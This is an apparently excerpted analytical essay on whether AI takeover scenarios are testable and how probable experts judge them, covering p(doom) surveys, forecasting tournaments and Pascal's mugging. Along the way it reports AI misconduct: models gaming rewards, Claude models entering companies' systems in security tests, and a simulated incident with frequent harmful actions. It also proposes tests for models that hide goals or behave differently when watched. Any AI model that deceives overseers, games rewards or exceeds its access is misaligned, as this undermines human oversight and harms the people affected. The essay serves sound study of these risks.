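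Researchers can test the premises behind the scenario before a superintelligence exists. They can check whether AI surpasses people at particular tasks, whether it pursues goals through long projects, whether training produces the goals developers intended, and how easily people can stop a system that misbehaves. Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear meltdown in much the same way, from what they know about pumps, valves and operators.

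The comparison with a reactor is limited because engineers have already tested pumps much like those in the next reactor, while a superintelligence would differ from every tested model in the abilities that make it dangerous. A direct test would require a system with a real chance of taking control, and running one is unacceptable because a failure would be irreversible. The lack of such a test is therefore not evidence for or against the scenario.

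Yudkowsky has also argued that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict that it will win. This example gives his argument limited support, because the beginner can rely on the program's many past wins. People who understand an end point can also usually predict some of the events leading up to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years can say where to point a telescope to see it next month.

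Another reader on the Forum defended arguments that rely on logic rather than observation. The reader argued that if someone can describe a strategy for deceiving trainers that present models are too weak to carry out, that alone is a reason to worry about stronger ones. This is fair, but the strategy shows only that deception is possible. Judging how probable it is still requires observations.

Falsifiability is a crude standard. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* argues that it replaces the complicated ways in which evidence supports a claim with one supposedly easy test. Many reasonable claims about risk are probabilities, which no single observation can refute. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain is compatible with either a wet day or a dry one, but people can judge the forecaster after a few hundred days. Nobody can build up a record like that for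 an event that could happen only once, so the evidence has to come from testing smaller predictions.

### The same demand on the other side

Andreessen's a16z essay begins by saying that AI will not destroy the world. He argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He never says what would change his mind. If he means that only living things can have goals, nothing a machine did could count against his claim, which would make it as hard to refute as the one he attacks. But chess programs already have goals if having a goal just means steering towards a result. He also claims that people control AI like any other technology. This can be tested, and the Claude models that entered real companies' systems during security tests are some evidence against it.

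Barnett and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that repeated testing and correction will keep AI safe. This approach worked for cars, planes and electricity, and OpenAI's models became easier to control from one version to the next. But their claim, too, is about the future and is compatible with almost any result. A fault that developers find and fix counts as a success for the method, and one they haven't fixed yet may be fixed in the next version. Only a disaster too large to correct would clearly refute the claim.

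A firmer commitment would include a number and a date. For example, Barnett and colleagues could predict that the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident will fall from about 30 percent to below 1 percent by the end of 2027, even when models don't recognise the test. They could also agree to lose some confidence if the rate doesn't fall that far.

Sceptics can also explain away too much. A reader on the Forum complained that when researchers produce deceptive behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial. That objection is sometimes right, for instance when testers put the goal in the model's instructions. But if sceptics discount every experiment because someone designed it, and every real incident because someone made a mistake, nothing could count as evidence against their view.

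### Predictions to check before any catastrophe

A prediction can test the scenario only if the two sides expect different results. Barnett and colleagues note that people rarely, if ever, catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plots. But a hostile AI with no chance of success would have little reason to plot, so both sides can expect few such plots.

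Reward gaming is equally unhelpful as a test, because researchers knew about it before Yudkowsky began writing about friendly AI, and anyone who predicted it later deserves little credit for foresight. A commenter on the Forum cites *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a target but lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles near its starting point.

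The rapid progress of AI since 2014 supports Bostrom against people who thought machines would never do most intellectual work, but not against Barnett and colleagues, who also expect very capable AI. The observations in the table would help to decide between his view and theirs.

| What researchers could examine | Result that would count for the scenario | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
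| First attempts at deception | Models begin, without prompting, to hide goals of their own, clumsily at first and then more skilfully | Over several generations, models that can deceive well on request never do so for goals of their own |
| Where goals come from | A model pursues the same long-term aim in unrelated tasks, even when its instructions change | Its aims come from its instructions and end with the task |
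| Response to opportunity | It takes money or access it doesn't need more often when it is likely to succeed and unlikely to be noticed | It does so equally often whatever the odds, or not at all |
| Effect of correction | Training removes a fault only where the model thinks someone is watching | The fault also disappears where the model thinks nobody is watching |
| Search for planted goals | Investigators miss most of the hostile goals that colleagues have secretly trained into capable models | They find nearly all the planted goals, and no hostile goals in ordinary models |

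It is useful to test whether a model misbehaves less when it is likely to be caught, because a model with a long-term plan should hold back then, while a reckless one would not.

The search for planted goals is the only test in the table for which researchers know the right answer in advance. If investigators found 90 percent of planted goals, raised no false alarms, and then found nothing in an ordinary model, the chance that it had a hostile goal would fall from 10 to about 1 percent. This assumes that an accidental goal would be as easy to find as a planted one. It may be harder, so researchers should hide goals in as many different ways as they can.

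Both sides should state their expectations before seeing the results. Suppose defenders of the scenario give a certain result a 60 percent chance and critics give it 20 percent. If it happens, the odds in favour of the scenario triple, so someone who started at 5 percent should move to about 14 percent. If it doesn't, the odds halve, and that person should drop to about 2.6 percent. One result wouldn't settle the argument, but several independent ones could move even a firm sceptic or believer a long way.

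### Which version of the charge survives

The charge that the scenario is untestable fails against the scenario itself, because people can test its premises and many of its early signs. Danaher's version succeeds only against someone who says that no amount of good behaviour could be evidence that an AI is safe. Bostrom comes close to saying this in places, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that a skilled deceiver's good behaviour is little evidence of safety.

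Barnett and colleagues are right to question how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain how a kind of machine that nobody has built will behave, and near-certainty needs a record of successful predictions that their rivals did not also make. Reward gaming and the general progress of AI don't provide one. Carlsmith's estimate is easier to defend because he claimed much less and divided his argument into steps that others can check. Andreessen is certain that AI will never have goals of its own, but he has no such record either.

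Even good results on every test in the table would leave untested the step from systems that people can still correct to one that they can't. Experiments on increasingly strong models can make that step smaller but can't remove it, so any probability someone assigns to the whole scenario will depend partly on judgment.

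## How probable informed people think it is, and why they differ

People who work on AI call their best guess at the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". The term reached a much wider public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had learned that leading researchers put the chance at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher.

Individual estimates range from almost zero to almost 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio, and less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

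Averaging such a list would mean little, because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. In surveys and forecasting tournaments, many people at least answer the same question, though their answers measure informed opinion rather than the risk itself.

### The largest survey of AI researchers

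In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Nearly all of them estimated how good or bad it would be, in the long run, for machines to outperform human workers at every task. Randomly assigned groups also each answered one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

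| What respondents estimated the chance of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that outperform people at every task have extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

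The question about inability to control AI comes closest to Bostrom's scenario, since the others also cover disasters in which people use AI as a weapon. It also produced the highest median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The median was probably higher because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

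Many respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues doubted that some AI systems would take actions to gain power by 2043, which is one of the steps in Bostrom's argument. The survey listed eleven traits that some AI systems might have by then, and this was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

These figures are three years old. The medians were the same in the 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, but researchers' expected date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier between the two surveys.

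### How the same opinions give different numbers

Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, but the mean is 16 percent because one pessimist pulls it up. The researchers' answers had a similar shape. The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to someone who has no view of their own and considers all five people equally likely to be right, because it includes the one-in-five chance that the pessimist is right.

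The order of questions may matter too. One group in the survey estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and two other occupations, and then when they could replace workers in every occupation. The group's combined forecast gave an even chance of the last by 2116. Another group, asked directly when machines could do every task, gave an even chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues don't know how much of the 69-year gap comes from thinking about particular jobs first and how much from asking about "occupations" rather than "tasks".

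The largest known effect comes from a separate survey of college graduates. Those who were shown the odds of various rare events and asked to answer in odds gave estimates of the risk from AI almost a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. People who think in percentages tend to choose from 1 to 99, and "1 percent" feels small. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on experts, who had mostly formed their views beforehand. A reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the results enormously. For example, a thousandfold drop would turn 3 percent into 3 in 100,000.

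Organisations can also misreport the answers. In 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The average prediction was 23 percent, but the institute first published this as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

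### Who answers

Only 15 percent of the researchers who received the 2023 survey replied. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the field's concern. The respondents' mean answer was 16.2 percent. If the other 85 percent would have averaged 5 percent, the mean for the whole field would be just under 7 percent. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and paying respondents $50. They looked for signs of it and found none large enough to change the results much.

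*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event about AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began. Researchers had given 16.2 percent on nearly the same question. The slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but self-selection probably explains much of it.

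Experts also differ in how much they know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about its basic concepts. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. This could be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

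### Experts against superforecasters

Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 89 experts on various dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. They spent four months exchanging arguments in teams and could earn money for persuading others. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

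| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither definition covers permanent subjugation, so the forecasts leave out part of Bostrom's scenario, while the researchers' survey included it.

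The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, and they were not typical of the field. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts of all kinds had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Their skill might reflect good judgment, or it might reflect familiarity with other participants, since the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

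After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. Part of the superforecasters' optimism therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive in time to do harm.

### How the first forecasts turned out

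By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

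AI researchers made similar mistakes. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and it took less than three.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups in the tournament were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Most importantly for the argument about catastrophe, the best short-run forecasters were about as worried about the long run as everyone else.

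The results therefore don't show whose estimate of the danger is better, but they weaken one reason for a low estimate. A superforecaster who doubted that AI would advance quickly should now move towards 1 percent, the group's estimate of the danger if it did. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

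### A debate that moved almost nobody

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so the institute tried a more intensive method. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups read, wrote forecasts and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

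The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public since the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

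Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Averaged over both possible answers, learning the result would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. A striking discovery could have a larger effect, but a sceptic who tripled an estimate of 0.12 percent would reach only 0.36 percent.

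The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI seek power or help to create lethal technologies. The worried group cared more about whether alignment research succeeded. The economic effects of AI over the next few years would have changed few minds on either side.

Over longer periods the groups agreed much more. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. But they differed greatly over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group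 and 2450 for the sceptics.

The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation for the earlier tournament, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The same bias could make a sceptic's estimate too low.

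### Facts, predictions and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026 into separate premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions. In each pair they looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

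About 40 percent of the root disagreements were over causes and effects, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could restrain a dangerous one. Another 26 percent were over predictions, such as whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Present facts accounted for 19 percent, values for 11 and definitions for 4. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both considered human extinction unacceptable and largely agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

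Values mattered much more when guests discussed AI companions, where about a third of the disagreements were about what makes a relationship good. On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues used a very different method from the structured debate and reached the same conclusion.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Speakers also often leave premises unstated, and the language models had to fill in at least one for three-quarters of the conclusions on all subjects. The guests were mostly arguing about whether a catastrophe will happen. Two people who agreed on a 5 percent chance could still disagree about what to do, and values would probably matter more in that disagreement, as they did in Häggström's objections to Bostrom's proposed timing.

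### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. His main concern is reward gaming.

Christiano knows these training methods unusually well, and the evidence that models game their rewards is good. The inference from that to a takeover within three years is much less certain, and it is one expert's judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's p(doom) as 46 percent, with no date or definition, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of a takeover by 2029. The deadline makes the warning easier to check than most. If 2029 ends without a takeover or a serious attempt at one, that would be a reason to trust similar warnings less.

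### Whether "low probability" is a fair description

Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260. That is low in absolute terms, but it is five times their estimate for nuclear war and more than a third of their estimate for all causes combined. When they divided a hypothetical extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, they gave the largest share to AI. A sceptic in the structured debate wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

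The typical AI researcher in 2023 thought catastrophe unlikely but not negligible. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of survey respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance. The field as a whole therefore doesn't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't share Yudkowsky's near-certainty either. Christiano, Bengio and the worried half of the structured debate don't think the probability is low.

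How serious a given probability is also depends on the period it covers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many official risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A 5 percent chance spread evenly over a century is only about 0.25 percent in any five years, far below that limit. A risk rightly called high over three years could well exceed it.

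## Whether a small or unknown probability justifies action

The more people stand to lose, the smaller a risk must be before they can reasonably ignore it. A 1 percent chance of collapse is a good reason to close a bridge, even though the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic. Bostrom has argued that an existential catastrophe would be so much worse than any other loss that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs almost anything else people could achieve. However, the same reasoning can justify absurd decisions.

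### The expected-value argument

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes our own. Assuming 10 trillion stars with 10 billion people around each, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. By his calculation, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

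In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made the same point without space travel. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years. That allows 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose somebody reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

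10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

This tiny reduction is therefore worth 100 million lives. Bostrom proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called "maxipok".

The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up without limit, and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, even if that person might never be born. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the death of everyone would end human history.

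People who don't count future generations estimate a much smaller loss from extinction. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that, on this view, extinction would cost the people then alive about 40 years of life each, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. He added that if some of those people might live long enough to benefit from far better technology, they would also have a reason to want it soon. His 2026 paper on timing develops this idea.

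### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom also wrote the best-known story about where such calculations can lead, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic the next day to give Pascal extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, 99 more than the wallet is worth. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

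If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more. Pascal would be safe only if the probability he assigned to a promise fell at least as fast as the promise grew. Earlier in the story it does. He thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would pay him 100 livres, but far less chance of 20,000, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much. It is harder to say why a magician who could provide 10 quadrillion days would be a hundred times less likely to provide 1,000 quadrillion.

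Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with Bostrom's figures for existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing a vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the stranger says Pascal must buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the pint a one in a million chance of making the difference. The pint therefore has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction, and with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, it saves ten lives on average. The stranger adds that every choice Pascal makes slightly affects the risk of extinction. For example, he might crash into a diplomat on the way to a shop, just as the diplomat was about to prevent a nuclear war.

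### Three ways out, and what they cost

Someone asked to hand over their wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward can refuse if they ignore tiny probabilities or limit how valuable an outcome can be. Otherwise, they have to accept that paying is right. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that all three positions have implausible consequences.

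In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.8 percent, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night. To avoid this, the owner must at some point turn down a vastly larger reward because of a tiny extra risk.

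The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested **ignoring tiny probabilities** in 1714. This gives a person grounds to refuse the mugger, but the result can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Ten more years of life could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable, and a person who ignored them one by one would see no value in the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas consider a repaired version that ignores only the very best and very worst results of a choice, but they find that it still leads people to refuse good offers. Kosonen's doctoral thesis (2022) examines another problem, "money pumps", which are series of trades that a person accepts one at a time and that leave the person worse off at the end.

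**Limiting the value of outcomes** means that beyond some point, additional happy lives add almost nothing, so the mugger can't promise enough to outweigh the low probability that he will deliver. But the value of helping people now would then depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if distant galaxies had once been full of happy beings, the world might already be close to the limit. Rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then hardly matter, which seems plainly wrong.

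**Accepting the result** has few defenders. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* compares two uses of $2,000: preventing one death from malaria with certainty, or funding research with a minute chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson concludes that people should accept even gambles like the second, because every theory that avoids them has worse implications. Someone would then almost certainly die for nothing. Wilkinson answers that human intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the gamble is absurd, but it doesn't support taking the gamble.

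Philosophers have not settled whether an extremely small chance can justify action, and Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote to the 2013 paper that such chances raise unresolved problems. A case for planning is therefore much stronger if it doesn't depend on solving those problems.

### Whether planning for superintelligence is a mugging

The probability that a catastrophe will happen is different from the probability that one more year of work will prevent it. Suppose the chance of Bostrom's scenario is 1 percent, and 100,000 person-years of work would reduce it to 0.9 percent. All that work together then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and each person-year has, on average, a 1 in 100 million chance.

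Defenders of planning sometimes say that a 1 percent danger is far more likely than the mugger's threat. That is true, but it doesn't show that any particular project has a reasonable chance of helping. Critics make the opposite mistake if they dismiss the whole programme because each contribution is so small. If all the workers ignored their one chance in 100 million each, together they would give up one chance in 1,000.

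In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) observes that it is hard to find a rule that excludes long-term projects without also excluding wearing seatbelts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo also calls it naive to prioritise preventing extinction above everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion. Kosonen similarly argues, in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that people who treat tiny probabilities as zero should still be longtermists.

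A government deciding on the whole programme should consider the whole programme's effect. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone is worth eight million lives on average, not counting future generations. By the same calculation, even the single year of work is worth 80 lives.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the work reduces the risk by a tenth, which nobody has measured. The work could have no effect or increase the risk. Nielsen fears that alignment research does the latter by speeding up the race to build stronger systems. When the estimated effect is as small as one in 100 million, a slight error can mean that the work does harm instead of good. Balfour's Pascal has the same problem when choosing between shops, since for either one he can invent a story in which going there saves the world. Pascal has only the stranger's word to go on, but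 researchers can learn something about whether a safety measure works by trying it on existing AI systems.

Planning by a government or a large company is not a Pascal's mugging if the probability of disaster is anywhere near 1 percent and the plan has a real chance of working. An individual's claim that a tiny contribution outweighs all other good causes, because 10¹⁶ lives depend on it, is much closer to one.

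### Thorstad's criticism of the sums

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones. He objects that the usual calculations greatly exaggerate how many future lives one successful effort to reduce existential risk would save.

Bostrom's calculation treats a reduction in risk as a chance of securing the entire billion years. But if humanity avoids extinction this century, it will face new dangers in the next, and in each of the ten million centuries after that. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average after this one. With a billion lives in each, preventing a catastrophe now would save about 5 billion lives, including those in this century, instead of 10,000 trillion.

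Applying Thorstad's method to Bostrom's example shows how much depends on later risk:

| Risk in each later century | Lives saved by preventing extinction this century | Value of lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 billion | 50 lives |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| One in a million | 1,000 trillion | 10 million lives |
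| None | 10,000 trillion | 100 million lives |

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives is right only if later risk is practically zero. People who worry about existential risk often estimate that risk at 15 to 20 percent for this century alone. The more dangerous they expect later centuries to be, the less they can expect humanity to gain by surviving this one. To avoid this conclusion, they have to assume that today's danger is temporary and that later centuries will be almost free of it, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. He doubts that anything people do today could reduce the dangers of the distant future by so much.

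A safe superintelligence might cause such a fall by guarding against other dangers. Even a 1 percent chance that later risk would drop to one in a million would by itself make the reduction in the table worth 100,000 lives. But the argument then relies on multiplying a speculative probability by an enormous number, as the mugger's does.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions whether the background risk is high. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that the 0.1 percent a year used in the British government's Stern Review of climate change is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that rate, or about 1 percent a century, the reduction is worth 1,000 lives, which is far more than 50 but still far less than 100 million.

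The number of future people may be small for another reason. Thorstad cites demographers who project that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Projections over centuries are very uncertain, and these leave out any digital minds. But with 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction in risk would be worth 300 lives.

Thorstad also shows that such corrections can change a practical decision. One study assessed a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk from engineered diseases by 1 percent. Under the study's most favourable model, each year of life saved would cost between 13 cents and $5. If the programme affects only this century's risk, and the total risk from all causes is 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, above the roughly $100 he estimates for the best global health charities.

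These criticisms greatly weaken the claim that existential risk should come before everything else, but they have little effect on the argument based on the eight billion people alive today, who would lose their lives or their freedom in Bostrom's scenario whatever happened in later centuries.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculations so far work only if people can put a number on the risk. Bostrom argues that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty.

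He also points out that when an analysis produces a tiny probability, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 percent. The possibility of error alone then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

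This should make people cautious about any estimate close to zero, including LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent. It should also lower estimates close to 100 percent. Someone might be 99 percent sure of doom if their reasoning is right, but think there is a 20 percent chance that it is wrong, in which case the risk would be only 10 percent. Their overall estimate should then be about 81 percent.

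Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They think nobody can prove or disprove such predictions, only judge how plausible they are. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst possible outcome and more on the conditions that would have to exist first, such as who owns the infrastructure and how institutions use AI. This is useful advice because those conditions are easier to observe. But governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime, even if they decide to do nothing.

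### Precaution and worst cases

The precautionary principle is a common answer to uncertainty about serious harm. Its mild form holds that lack of proof does not justify delaying protective measures. This supports some planning for superintelligence but does not specify how much. Its strict form requires anyone who wants to do something potentially disastrous to show first that it is safe. Nobody can show this for superintelligence, so development would have to stop.

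Vermeer, of the RAND extinction study, rejects that conclusion in Scientific American because people value AI's benefits. Applied consistently, the strict principle would also forbid the shutdown, because nobody can show that a world without advanced AI is safe. People would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and humanity might face a pandemic without its best defence.

Most of AI's benefits would still be available after a delay, though not to people who died in the meantime, whereas a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to recover. Vermeer's reply is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a pause of a year or two.

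Another rule, maximin, is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom rejects it because extinction is possible whatever people do. For example, a change in the structure of empty space might already be spreading towards us from a remote galaxy. Since every action has the same worst outcome, maximin would favour whatever is most enjoyable if extinction is near. Maxipok avoids this because it takes into account how probable the catastrophe is.

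### Measures that work under many assumptions

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Emergency plans and better security cost 1 unit and reduce the risk by a fifth. A long ban costs 50 units in lost benefits and reduces the risk by nine-tenths. These invented figures give the following expected costs, including the remaining risk:

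| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.1 | 10 | 200 |
| Plans and security | 1.1 | 9 | 161 |
| Long ban | 50 | 51 | 70 |

Plans and security are better than no preparation if the risk is above 0.5 percent, and a ban is better than plans and security only if the risk is above 7 percent. Officials who put the risk at 1 percent and at 5 percent would choose the same policy. A colleague who put it at 0.1 percent would consider the plans a net loss, but only of 0.8 units. Someone who put it at 20 percent would find them badly inadequate.

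Real measures may also bring benefits unrelated to superintelligence. Vermeer thinks AI safety research is worth funding even for people who don't believe AI could cause extinction, because the same practices reduce smaller, more certain harms.

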